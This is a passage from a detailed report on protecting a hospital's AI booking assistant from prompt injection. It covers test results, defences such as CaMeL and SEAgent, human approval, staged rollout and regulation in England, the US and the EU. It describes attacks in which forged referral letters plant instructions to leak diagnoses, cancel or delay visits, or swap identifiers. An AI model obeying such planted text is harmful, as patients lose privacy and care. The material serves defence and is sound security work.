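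A more capable model does not necessarily resist attacks better. Dziemian and colleagues compared how often attacks succeeded against 13 models with the models' scores on a set of graduate-level science questions. They found only a weak correlation (−0.31), which could easily be chance with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. A hospital that switches to a newer model for more reliable appointment booking also has to repeat the adversarial test.

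### Identified users and narrow tools

Suppliers can object that such rates exaggerate the danger to a booking assistant, because its users have signed in under their own names, it has only a few tools, and no patient will attack it thousands of times for prize money.

Good evidence supports this. Dziemian and colleagues showed attackers the whole conversation and told them exactly which tool call to aim for, and describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. The DeepMind experiment switched off the protections that normally surround the Gemini models, and its attacker broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 97 of 100 scenarios. When the protections were on, a different attacker broke the same model in only 6 of 80 scenarios, but that attacker was weaker, had only 25 tries (a sixth as many), and pursued openly harmful goals from an older benchmark.

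The 2025 competition also included a scenario that tests the objection. The assistant was a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients. Its instructions identified the current user and prohibited opening anyone else's record. The tool it used to fetch patient information accepted any patient's number, so those instructions were the only protection for the other 99 patients' records. This is about as narrow as an assistant can be, and participants still obtained other patients' records from every model.

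If the software had taken the patient's identity from the login session, as Quarkslab's repaired tool does, none of those conversations could have opened another patient's record through that tool. Where ordinary software blocks an attacker's goal in this way, the objection is correct, and laboratory rates for the model alone greatly overstate the risk. Requiring a login and limiting the assistant to a few tools are not enough without that check.

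An attacker can still plant a letter to try to get the assistant to cancel the signed-in patient's own visit or send a false message to reception. Narrow tools give little protection here, because the attacker wants the very action the tool exists to perform. The later competition used similar harmful actions that were close to the assistant's normal work, such as marking an email about an urgent deadline as read.

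Identifying users also does not protect against text that senders plant in referral letters, and attacks using planted text succeeded at higher rates in both the 2025 competition and OpenAI's tests.

For signed-in patients, the objection is strongest on the number of tries, because someone who attacks the assistant 200 times leaves a record under their own name. If staff notice and stop them after five tries, the chance of success at a rate of 1% per try falls from 87% to about 5%. Letter senders get little feedback from the clinic, but they may be able to practise elsewhere on the same commercial model and send only what has worked. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models those attacks had first beaten, at least half worked again. A letter from a sender who has practised could therefore be far more likely to work than an average single try.

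Larkfield should therefore test its own assistant with its own tools and checks switched on, and assess the results separately for each of the tester's goals. If a tester opens another patient's record even once, the software that should have prevented it has a fault, which the clinic can find and fix. Attempts to cancel the signed-in patient's own visit will instead give a success rate. A better model may lower that rate, but no number of failed attempts will show that it is zero.

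## Limits that hold when the model is deceived

Larkfield's developers should assume that a referral letter will eventually deceive the model, however well it does in adversarial tests, and should build the surrounding software so that a deceived model can do little harm. Patient-bound credentials already prevent the model from accessing other patients' records. The software needs further limits to protect the signed-in patient's own appointments and diagnoses.

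### Separating reading from acting

At Larkfield, the model that reads the letters also chooses the tool calls. In 2023 Willison proposed dividing this work between two models, and in 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues turned the idea into a working system, CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that a planning model sees only trusted instructions and decides which tools to call, while a reading model handles the untrusted text and has no tools.

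Suppose a patient asks the assistant to move her cardiology appointment to the date that her family doctor recommends in a letter. A CaMeL-style assistant would proceed like this:

1. The planning model receives her sentence and the tool descriptions. It writes a short program that fetches the letter, extracts the recommended date, finds slots near it, lets her choose one and moves the appointment.
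2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the letter. The planning model never sees it.
3. The reading model receives the letter and returns a date.
4. The interpreter stores the date with a label. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes, labels record where a value came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the clinic's policies, and it refuses any call that breaks one.

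The letter cannot add a tool call, because the program existed before any model read the letter, but it can still supply a false date. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this weakness in a smart-home test. The homeowner asked CaMeL to give a daughter access to the house, using the ID in a recent message. Planted text in the message replaced the ID, so the program ran as planned but gave the attacker access.

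Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) estimated in *The LLMbda Calculus* how much the separation achieves by itself. They sorted 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack from AgentDojo, a widely used set of tests for planted text. In 97 pairings, the attack needed a tool call that the program for the user's task would never contain. In the other 47, the program could already do what the attacker wanted. In a hospital, a program for moving an appointment has no reason to send a message, so planted text in a letter could not make it leak diagnoses that way. But the program does have to cancel an appointment, and the planted text might influence which one.

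Rules on data flow are meant to close that gap. Larkfield could require that the appointment number in a cancellation come from the EHR's appointment list and never from a letter. It could also allow diagnoses to go only to the patient and the staff treating her.

### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

Several teams have since tested CaMeL. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it with an attack program that rewrote its planted text based on whether each version worked. In the table, the linked-agent results come from Peters-Gill's team, the banking results from Garby's and the workplace-chat results from Ma's.

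| Test | Change | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked agents, five models | CaMeL added, without policies | 12.9% to 0.2% | 21.6 points fewer |
| Banking, GPT-5.2 | CaMeL's policies switched on | 0.4% to 0% | 66.7% to 37.5% |
| Banking, MiMo-v2.5 | CaMeL's policies switched on | 1.0% to 0% | 70.8% to 37.5% |
| Workplace chat, Claude Haiku 4.5 | CaMeL added | 3.8% to 0% | 95.2% to 23.8% |

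The average of 12.9% comes mostly from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacks in that test never worked on GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that a better attacker might still succeed. They measured the loss of usefulness on a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, and it was 13.4 points for the two strongest models. One member of the team also helped create CaMeL. The banking figures for usefulness are imprecise because they come from only 16 tasks.

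Of the ten defences that Ma and colleagues tried, CaMeL was the most effective against adaptive attacks. Attack success stayed below 6% in every set of tasks they report for it. CaMeL also reduced usefulness the most on four of their five models.

Most of the failures that Peters-Gill's team examined arose because the planning model fixes its program before reading any data. If the doctor's letter says the patient needs a blood test before her visit, an ordinary assistant can offer to book one, but a CaMeL-style assistant can do so only if its program already allowed for it. Policies block other tasks, such as paying a bill whose amount and payee appear only in an untrusted file.

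These tests cover a much wider range of requests than a clinic's booking assistant would receive. Larkfield's developers could write and review fixed programs for the most common requests, such as moving or cancelling a visit, and would probably lose less. Nobody appears to have measured this in a clinic.

The guarantee also holds only if the software keeps the labels at every step. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports tests of attacks whose text falsified data instead of giving instructions. These attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence and 25.0% with the two models separated. Switching on CaMeL's policies lowered the rate only to 23.1%, because the software dropped the label whenever the reading model extracted a value. A stricter tracking mode lowered the rate to 0%.

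Labels can also miss information that a program reveals by leaving a value unchanged. Suppose a program starts with the note "diabetic: yes" and changes it to "no" if the diagnosis is missing from the record. For a diabetic patient, the program never makes the change, so the note keeps its original public label even though it discloses a diagnosis. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's tracking could miss such leaks.

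Connected assistants need a further safeguard. If Larkfield's assistant quotes a letter in a request to a pharmacy's agent, that agent may treat the quotation as part of its instructions. All the attacks that still succeeded in the linked-agent test worked this way. Peters-Gill's team stopped them by sending outside text in a separate field that the receiving agent's planning model could not access. This lowered usefulness by another 3.2 points on average.

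### Mandatory access control

Under mandatory access control, a central policy determines which information may lead to which action, whatever the program requests. In January 2026, Ji's team applied this to assistants in a framework called SEAgent. SEAgent lets the model choose its next step after reading, but checks each step against what the model has already read.

The hospital first labels every tool by what it acts on, whether it reads or changes something, how sensitive the action is, and whether the tool's results are trustworthy and private. As the assistant works, SEAgent records how information moves between tools in a graph. Before each tool call, it checks the graph for a path that a policy prohibits. One policy blocks any change of moderate or high sensitivity after the assistant has read unchecked outside text. Another blocks emails after the assistant has read highly sensitive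 personal data.

On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time without protection and never with SEAgent. Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on different tasks, where the share of correct tool calls fell from 72.97% to 68.29% with SEAgent's memory switched on. They call the difference modest, but the share fell from 74.39% to 50.00% on tasks that needed two tools and rose on tasks that needed three or more.

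In a version of the test without the memory, SEAgent wrongly blocked only two tasks. In both, the assistant had read Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or register an appointment. The team suggests labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would prevent these errors, but it would also remove the protection against text planted on a site that anyone can edit.

Larkfield would have the same problem immediately, because its record summary includes outside letters and SEAgent's policy could block every booking made after the assistant reads it. The clinic would have to split the summary into two tools, one returning appointments from the EHR's own fields and the other returning letters. An ordinary request to move a visit would then need only the appointment tool, so a planted letter would never enter the conversation.

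Two of SEAgent's settings are too permissive for a clinic. It allows any action that no policy covers, so a wrongly labelled tool could run without restriction. When a policy requires the user's approval, SEAgent also offers a permanent exception, which a hurried user might choose. A clinic should block actions that no policy covers and let only administrators grant permanent exceptions.

No one appears to have tested SEAgent independently so far. Ma's team did test Progent, which also restricts tool calls by policy. Progent reduced usefulness by at most 7 percentage points on AgentDojo. But on more open-ended tasks, GPT-4o-mini completed 6.7% with Progent and 46.7% without it. Good results on predictable requests may therefore not carry over to unusual ones.

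### Narrow parameters, caps and cancellations that can be undone

Larkfield can add simpler limits to the tools. Each tool can restrict its parameters, the details that the model supplies, to fixed types. The cancellation tool can let the model choose only from the patient's own upcoming visits. The messaging tool can limit recipients to a short list, such as the patient and the cardiology desk, and replace most free text with standard messages.

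Fixed types also limit how much information can leak. A field with *n* permitted values carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so a choice among eight reasons for cancelling carries at most three. That is too little for a list of diagnoses, whereas a 500-character free-text message could hold the whole list. But the limit applies to each call separately, so ten calls with such a choice could carry 30 bits.

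Caps limit how many times a deceived assistant can repeat a booking, provided that ordinary software does the counting rather than the model. If each patient may hold only two future cardiology appointments, a program trying to fill 40 free slots would need 20 patients' accounts. The cap should apply to each patient rather than each session, because an attacker can start a new session.

A cap on cancellations per patient won't stop a letter planted in 500 files from causing one cancellation in each. Larkfield also needs a limit for the whole clinic. If patients normally cancel 60 visits a day through the assistant, the software could pause cancellations at 120 and alert staff. An attacker could trigger the pause on purpose, so patients must still be able to cancel by telephone.

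A cancellation does less harm if the patient can undo it. The software could keep the slot reserved for two hours and send a standard text message to the phone number on file, without involving the model. With 60 cancellations over a ten-hour day, about 12 slots would be on hold at any time (6 an hour × 2 hours). This is a real drawback for a busy department, and a hold does little good when the visit is less than two hours away. Nothing can undo the disclosure of a diagnosis, so the software has to prevent it.

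### Confirmation by patients and staff

A person can also confirm an action before it happens. The patient knows best whether she wants to cancel an appointment, and staff are better placed to judge whether a referral can wait, but neither can judge well if the action is described inaccurately.

A deceived model that writes its own confirmation request can present a cancellation as a routine update. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) proposes that trusted software display the exact effect of the action and that the approval cover only that effect. Larkfield's software would take the details from the EHR and show "Cancel cardiology, Thursday, 14:00. New appointment: none." If the model then changed any detail, the approval would no longer apply.

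Staff who approve each step separately can also miss harm that builds up over several steps. A staff member might let an assistant open a patient's diagnoses and later let it message a transport company, without noticing that the message includes the diagnoses. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends showing reviewers the combined consequence of the steps.

People approve many actions they should refuse, even when the prompt shows them the action. In an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who answered prompts during the task approved 40.3% (96 of 238) of the actions that went beyond what the task required. Participants who had written their own rules in advance approved 66.8%, but this figure covers only the actions that their rules referred back to them, so the difference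 doesn't show that writing rules made people careless.

Clinic staff may do better or worse. If they also approved 40% of hostile requests, and their decisions were independent, an attacker with five attempts would have about a 92% chance of getting at least one approved (1 − 0.6⁵).

Frequent prompts make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling computer files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, approval was automatic, sometimes because users had switched off prompts that could number hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt did not make the effect clear. Because the reports cover only failures, they don't show how often review works. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or time pressure rather than growing trust.

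A clinic therefore has to keep the number of prompts small. If staff spent 20 seconds on each of 1,000 requests a day, approval would take more than five and a half hours. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a design in which software blocks dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones, and sends only the rest to a person. The software classifies each action by how much harm it could do and whether anyone can undo it. If 20 requests a day remained, staff would need about seven minutes at the same pace, and could then spend longer on each one.

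Even an attentive reviewer needs an approval process that is hard to get wrong. In the London case, a staff member saved the wrong version of a summary. Software could have reduced that risk by discarding the original draft once a corrected version existed.

### A four-layer proposal for hospitals

Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, combine several of these limits in a workflow for health systems. Their Viewpoint article, published in October, proposes four layers:

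- **Access control:** the system identifies the user and limits the number of requests.
- **Input validation:** software screens prompts and outside documents for known patterns of attack.
- **Output governance:** a check confirms that each tool call is within the assistant's permitted functions.
- **Human review:** a clinician or administrator approves high-impact actions, such as changing a clinical record or making a referral.

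The article also assigns responsibility for each safeguard. For example, developers build the input screening, the hospital's IT security team manages logins and request limits, and clinicians approve consequential actions for individual patients.

Goh and colleagues intend the four layers to be independent, so that one failure does not compromise the whole system. But fewer than four may work against a planted letter. Sign-in checks do not stop the attack, because the letter's sender never signs in and the patient who triggers the attack is a legitimate user. Limits on the assistant's functions do not stop it either, because the assistant is allowed to cancel appointments. That leaves the input screen and human review, and a cancellation might not be reviewed if the hospital does not class it as high-impact.

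The input screen is a weak safeguard. In Ma's tests with GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard, a filter for planted text, blocked every attack from a fixed list, but 28.0% of attacks succeeded once the attacker adapted. It also removed so much harmless text that the number of completed tasks fell by a quarter to a half. Stricter rules on data flow would strengthen the third layer of the workflow.

No trial has tested the proposed workflow. Goh's team writes that it needs validation in real health care settings, including tests of whether it is feasible in different clinical workflows.

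### One hostile letter, with and without the limits

In a variation on the earlier example, the patient wants to move her visit to the date in her doctor's letter, but an outsider has forged the letter. The recommended date is three months away, and the letter contains planted instructions for the assistant to send her diagnoses to an outside recipient and cancel Thursday's appointment.

Without the limits, everything depends on whether the model ignores the planted text. If it doesn't, the clinic's software carries out each well-formed call.

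With the limits, different parts of the system determine each outcome.

| What the letter attempts | Without the limits | With the limits | Where the outcome is decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send diagnoses to an outsider | The model may send them | Nothing goes out | In the program, which has no message step, and in the fixed list of recipients |
| Cancel Thursday's visit without a replacement | The model may cancel it | The visit stays in place | In the tool, which books and cancels together or does neither |
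| Delay the visit by three months | The model may book the late date | The patient sees both dates and can refuse | At the patient's confirmation |
| Mislead the patient about her care | The reply may contain false advice | The reply may still contain false advice | In the patient's own judgement |

The attempt to delay the visit is the most likely to succeed against the limited version, because the reading model returns a valid date. The patient may accept the date because she believes her own doctor chose it. If triage staff have already entered a deadline for the visit in the EHR, the software can refuse any later slot, but a deadline taken from the forged letter would give no protection.

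The limits on tools do not prevent misleading replies either. If the patient asks what else the letter says, the assistant may wrongly tell her that she can stop taking a medicine before her visit. The assistant has changed nothing in the EHR and disclosed nothing to anyone else, so there is no tool call to block.

Some requests require the assistant to follow instructions in outside text, such as a referral letter. Garby's team built its own assistant, which withstood all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked it to read a file and pay as the file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the payment details. A staff assistant that books whatever a referral specifies could be misled in the same way. In Ma's tests without any defence, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside text, and 43.3% of the time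 when the user's request specified everything.

If a request relies on a letter, the clinic has to confirm that the letter is genuine before the assistant acts on it, for instance by accepting referrals only through a channel that verifies the sender. When a patient asks about a letter, the software can display the original, with its sender and date, beside the assistant's summary. The patient could then see whether the summary misstates a genuine letter, but she would still need to check with her doctor to detect a convincing forgery.

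## Approval before the assistant is connected

Before Larkfield connects its assistant to the real appointment book, someone has to decide whether the test results and the limits on the tools are good enough. A pass rate alone is not enough to decide this, so the clinic needs an assurance case, which is a written argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

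Larkfield could state that the assistant is for signed-in patients and their carers to book, move and cancel outpatient appointments through the portal and to ask about the patient's own record. The clinic needs a new case if it later wants the assistant to answer the telephone or advise on symptoms.

### An assurance case for Larkfield

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| No conversation can open another patient's record | Code that takes the patient's identity from the login, and logs in which the EHR refuses requests for anyone else | One record opened for the wrong person, or a new tool that accepts any patient number |
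| Planted text cannot send a patient's data to a stranger | The fixed list of recipients, and attack results for each entry point | One message to an outside recipient, or a new connector that can send data |
| A wrong or hostile booking change affects few patients, and staff can reverse it | Caps that ordinary software counts, and a rehearsal in which staff restore cancelled visits | A cap that restarts with each session, or slots that go to other patients before staff notice |
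| Booking errors stay below an agreed rate, and urgent symptoms reach a person | Functional results for each task over several runs, and about 300 emergency scenarios without a miss | A missed emergency, or a live error rate above the limit |
| Staff can switch the assistant off, and patients can still book | A timed rehearsal on a weekend | A switch that only the supplier can operate, or a telephone line with nobody to answer it |

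The claim about other patients' records allows no exceptions, so a percentage cannot support it. Testers can instead check every combination of tool and type of user. Four of the five tools, all except the search for free slots, act on a particular patient's data. Testers could try each of the four as a patient, as a parent with full access, as a parent with limited access and as a parent whose access has ended. Each time, they would try one action the user is entitled to and one the user is not. That would make 32 checks (4 × 4 × 2). The developers have to fix any wrong answer before launch.

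The claim about booking errors needs a numerical threshold, which the clinic should choose before testing starts. A clinic that sees a pass rate first, such as CareConnect's 91.8%, will probably decide that something near 91% is acceptable. Writing down in advance what would invalidate each claim also helps keep the clinic from fitting its standards to the results.

The case should also list its assumptions. Someone who signs in with a stolen portal password breaks the first claim, because the conversation opens somebody else's record, and none of the 32 checks would detect this. Larkfield therefore has to state that it assumes the person who signed in is the account holder, and explain why the portal's login is good enough to support that assumption.

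One established method for arguments of this kind is AMLAS, which is used to assure machine learning in autonomous systems. 8fold Governance's *Version 2 of DCB0129 and DCB0160*, a consultancy's blog post, reports that the NHS has highlighted the method. AMLAS suits a developer who trains a model and can document its data. A clinic that rents a commercial language model cannot document the training, so most of its evidence has to come from the software around the model.

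### Access in stages

No test before launch reproduces real patients, so the clinic should widen the assistant's access gradually. The numbers in the table are illustrative, and the clinic should set its own before each stage begins.

| Stage | What the assistant can do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Use all its tools on invented patients | All 32 access checks pass, and the functional and adversarial results meet the limits |
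| Observation without action | Propose changes for copies of real requests, which software logs but does not carry out | Staff agree with at least 490 of 500 proposals, and no urgent symptom goes unnoticed |
| Reading one patient's data | Answer signed-in patients' questions about their own records | In four weeks, no log entry shows a second patient, and a sample of replies is correct |
| Capped booking changes | Make up to 50 changes a day, with each cancelled slot on hold for two hours | 1,500 changes without a serious booking error |
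| Wider use | Work with higher caps and in more departments | Monthly review, with a return to an earlier stage if a claim fails |

Observation does not put the appointment book at risk, but it gives limited evidence. If the assistant asks which doctor the patient prefers, nobody answers, so the rest of the booking cannot be compared with what staff did. Observation also sends real patients' words to the model, possibly on another company's servers, so the clinic must finish its privacy assessment before this stage, even though patients will not use the assistant until later.

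The stage with capped changes is slow because it takes many changes without a serious error to show that such errors are rare. By the 3/*n* rule, 1,500 changes without a serious error are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.2%, or one in 500. At 50 changes a day, reaching 1,500 takes 30 working days. Staff also have to check each change against what the patient asked for, which takes 50 hours in total at two minutes per change. Checking only a sample saves time but gives weaker evidence.

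Six weeks without an incident is good evidence that the assistant rarely makes ordinary errors, but not that it can resist attacks, since nobody may have tried one. The clinic should therefore repeat the adversarial test at each stage that gives the assistant a new tool or a new source of text.

British regulators may adopt a similar approach for medical devices. In September, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent body set up by the UK's medicines and devices regulator (MHRA), proposed staged authorisation. Under the scheme described in MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), a new model would work under close supervision and tight limits until it had proved safe in real use. The government accepted all 44 of the Commission's recommendations on 6 October, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs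 recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). But it has committed only to exploring staged authorisation, and the timetable is not due until spring 2027. An assistant that is not a medical device would probably fall outside the scheme, so Larkfield would have to organise its own stages.

### England

Two standards cover the clinical risks of health software in England. DCB0129 applies to the company that develops a product and DCB0160 to the organisation that adopts it. The law requires both the company and the organisation to assess the risks, according to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*. The legal basis is the Health and Social Care Act 2012. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* adds that they must do this before anyone uses the system in patient care.

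According to NHS England's background notes, DCB0129 requires the supplier to run a process for managing clinical risk, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. The supplier's documents cannot replace the clinic's own assessment, because the supplier may know how often its assistant misreads a date but not that Larkfield puts outside letters in the record summary, or how many people answer the telephone there when the assistant fails.

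NHS England is reviewing both standards, partly to take account of AI and interconnected systems. Its consultation, *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026. A hospital approving an assistant this autumn should work to the existing standards and expect them to change.

The Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC) are a form on which suppliers describe a product's clinical safety, data protection, technical security, ability to work with other systems, and usability. The law does not require the form, but NHS buyers use it as a minimum standard, according to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Using the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)*. The NHS Innovation Service reports that a version with 25% fewer questions came out on 24 February 2026. Buyers had to stop using the old version by 6 April. NHS England's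 *Conduct a DTAC assessment* also applies the criteria to products that hospitals build themselves.

The closest NHS guidance to Larkfield's situation concerns telephone assistants in general practice. NHS England's *Virtual (AI) Receptionist Solutions* (2026) states that practices decide whether to sign a contract and must carry out the safety assurance. It also calls for other ways to reach the practice for patients who struggle with automated systems, and for a plan in case the assistant fails. The only service level it suggests is 99.9% availability during core hours, which allows roughly 2.7 hours of downtime a year, and it does not suggest a limit on wrong bookings.

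The advice also omits DCB0160, the standard that binds the practice itself, although it lists DTAC and DCB0129 as standards the product must meet. A reader pointed this out in a comment beneath Pulse's *GPs told to ensure they are not breaching contract*. A practice that follows the advice exactly might collect the supplier's documents and never assess its own risks.

There appears to be no national NHS guidance yet on assistants that call tools. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* (2025, with part dated July 2026) covers software that listens to a consultation and drafts notes. The UK government's *AI Insights* (2026) discusses agents in general office software. Digital Health's *Initiative launched for the safe use of agentic AI* (2025) describes TrustX, which plans to test how agents behave in real NHS and social care settings. Its supporters include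 founders of health technology companies, so buyers should ask who pays for each test.

Practices also need a data protection impact assessment, which sets out what personal data a system uses, why, where the data go and the risks to the people concerned. Essex LMC's *Due Diligence for Automated Tools* (2026), advice from a committee that represents local GPs, says practices adopting AI scribes must complete one before deployment. An assistant that reads the same records raises the same questions, such as whether the model's developer keeps the letters it receives. EU data protection law also requires an assessment when processing is likely to put people at high risk.

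### The United States

American hospitals have no single approval form for an AI assistant. The Security Rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, requires hospitals and the companies that handle records for them to assess risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic health information. For Larkfield, a leaked diagnosis would fall under confidentiality, and altered or lost appointments would fall under integrity and availability. The hospital should update this risk analysis before it gives an assistant a credential, because a new program that can read and change records creates new risks.

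The government proposed a much stricter HIPAA Security Rule in January 2025. It had expected to finish the rule by May 2026, but the latest federal agenda lists it as a long-term action projected for July 2027, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) notes that such dates are planning estimates and that the existing rule still applies. A supplier that describes its product as compliant with the new rule is referring to a proposal.

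The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. *Step 2* of its online guide for developers says that certain functions that support the administration of a health care facility are not devices. *Is my software a medical device?*, by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, lists scheduling and billing among these functions, so Larkfield's booking and cancellation tools would very probably not need FDA review.

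Developers use the guide to assess a product one function at a time, and the answer may change when the assistant discusses symptoms. Congress also excluded some software that supports clinical decisions, but only where it advises health professionals who can review the reasons for a recommendation themselves. This exclusion would not cover an assistant that tells a patient her chest pain can wait, because the advice goes to the patient. FDA reissued its guidance on decision support in January 2026 and later explained the update at a town hall.

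The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims warns that FDA may claim authority over a product because of how its maker promotes it, even if the product would otherwise fall outside the definition of a medical device. A supplier that advertises that its scheduling assistant "spots urgent cases" could turn it into a device. Hospitals should therefore read the supplier's marketing material as well as the technical documents.

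British regulators draw a similar boundary, but it is not fully settled. According to SSLMCs, which represents GPs in Surrey and Sussex, any AI scribe that summarises consultations needs at least the lowest class of medical device status. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that, under more recent MHRA guidance, some products intended only to transcribe, summarise or draft text for a clinician to review are not medical devices. A hospital whose assistant summarises records should check the date of any advice it follows.

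### The European Union

The EU's AI Act permits high-risk systems but imposes extra duties on them. A system can be classed as high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as certain medical devices, or because Annex III of the Act lists its purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, gives examples that apply directly to hospitals.

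| Intended purpose | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Scheduling medical appointments | Not as emergency triage |
| Prioritising patients in an emergency department | Yes |
| A chatbot that triggers emergency medical services in a hospital | Listed among the high-risk examples |
| A chatbot that assesses the urgency of mental health crises | Yes |
| Deciding for a public authority whether someone is eligible for a health service | Yes |

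The stated reason for leaving out appointment scheduling is that it has nothing to do with life-threatening emergencies. That reasoning would cover most of what Larkfield's assistant does. It is harder to apply when a patient mentions chest pain while moving an appointment. Sending her a fixed message to call an ambulance is quite different from triage. But if the model ranks callers by urgency and alerts the emergency department, the assistant looks much more like the Commission's high-risk examples.

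Public hospitals have a second high-risk boundary to consider. The draft treats a system that invites people to preventive screening as high-risk if it also evaluates their eligibility, and it treats a system that allocates scarce hours of home care as high-risk too. An assistant that offers patients any free slot does neither, but one that decides who deserves the last early slot could be said to influence access to care.

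Suppliers cannot avoid the high-risk classification by requiring a human to approve each decision or by dividing the work among several agents. The Commission looks at the intended purpose and assesses linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. A booking agent that sends its conversations to a separate triage agent might therefore lose its low-risk status. The Act allows exemptions for narrow procedural and preparatory tasks, and the draft's examples include translating an application.

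The duties for high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The law firm Arthur Cox gives the new date as 2 December 2027, and Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Both dates became law in July 2026. The classification guidelines were still a draft in May, so a hospital should check the final text before relying on an example from them.

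### Which rules mention attacks

A hospital could satisfy most of these rules without ever asking whether a planted letter can control its assistant.

| Rule | What it requires by way of attack testing |
|---|---|
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Apparently nothing by name, although a risk assessment can include attacks |
| DTAC | The form retired in April asked for an external penetration test |
| NHS advice on AI receptionists | Nothing by name, only general cyber security standards |
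| Data protection impact assessment | Nothing by name |
| HIPAA Security Rule in force | Nothing by name, although the risk analysis must cover vulnerabilities |
| Proposed HIPAA changes | A penetration test at least once a year |
| FDA exclusion for administrative software | Nothing |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Resistance to attacks, without adversarial testing by name |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Adversarial testing by name |

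In a penetration test, security specialists try to break into a system. They usually look for faults such as a page that shows data without a login, or a database that executes what a user types. Larkfield could pass such a test and still have an assistant that follows instructions written in a referral letter, because the letter arrives through a normal channel and the assistant uses only the access it already has.

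The only rule that explicitly mentions adversarial testing applies to developers of the most capable models. It covers large-scale risks from the model itself, and the developer cannot know which tools Larkfield has connected. A hospital that receives a report of this testing should treat it as evidence about the model, which is only one component of the assistant.

Hospitals can ask for more than the rules require. NHS England's *How DTAC works* tells buyers to put additional requirements in supplemental requests and not to repeat questions that the form already covers. A hospital could use a supplemental request to ask for separate results from attack tests on the version it is buying, which a supplier that has already run those tests can provide in two pages.

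### Who signs and who carries the risk

Four organisations share control of an assistant like Larkfield's, and none can give assurances about the whole system alone.

| Organisation | What it controls | What it should put in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital or clinic | The credential, the choice of tools, staffing and the telephone line | The assurance case and the decision to go live |
| Record vendor | Whether the EHR refuses requests outside the scope | What each scope permits, and what the EHR logs |
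| Assistant supplier | The prompt, the tools, the session checks and the caps | Its safety documents, and test results for the version on sale |
| Model developer | How well the model resists planted text, and when the model changes | How long it keeps data, and how much notice it gives of a new version |

Approval at the hospital should require more than one signature. The clinical safety officer can judge whether a missed referral is an acceptable risk but may know little about access tokens, and the reverse is true of the head of security. Each should sign the claims they understand, and a senior manager should sign the decision to go live. That manager also has to confirm that staff know how to report an incident and that a new model version will trigger another review.

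In England, much of the legal risk stays with the organisation that deploys the assistant. Essex LMC tells GPs that liability for an AI scribe that doesn't meet NHS standards falls on the deploying organisation or the individual user. Practices using a tool that does meet the standards "may still be liable" for negligence claims, according to NHS guidance on AI transcription quoted by Pulse. The software itself cannot be held liable because, as the law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* explains, AI has no legal personality in England and Wales. A group chaired by the Master of the Rolls, a senior judge, has been preparing a legal statement on liability for harm that AI causes.

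Suppose a planted letter makes the assistant cancel a heart patient's visit, and her condition worsens before anyone notices. She would probably claim against the clinic, because she dealt with the clinic. The clinic could reply that the model followed the letter, that the supplier's tool allowed a cancellation without a replacement visit, and that the EHR accepted the request. Those arguments would help it recover money only if its contracts assign responsibility for each failure. The clinic may have no contract with the model's developer, because the supplier bought access to the model.

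The Commission wants contracts to set out the risk controls and regulatory commitments of both the manufacturer and the healthcare provider. HTN reports that this is partly to avoid leaving frontline staff with full responsibility for what happens after deployment. Small clinics will find it hard to negotiate such terms individually. A standard contract for the whole NHS, or for a group of hospitals, would give them more influence.

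### How strict approval should be

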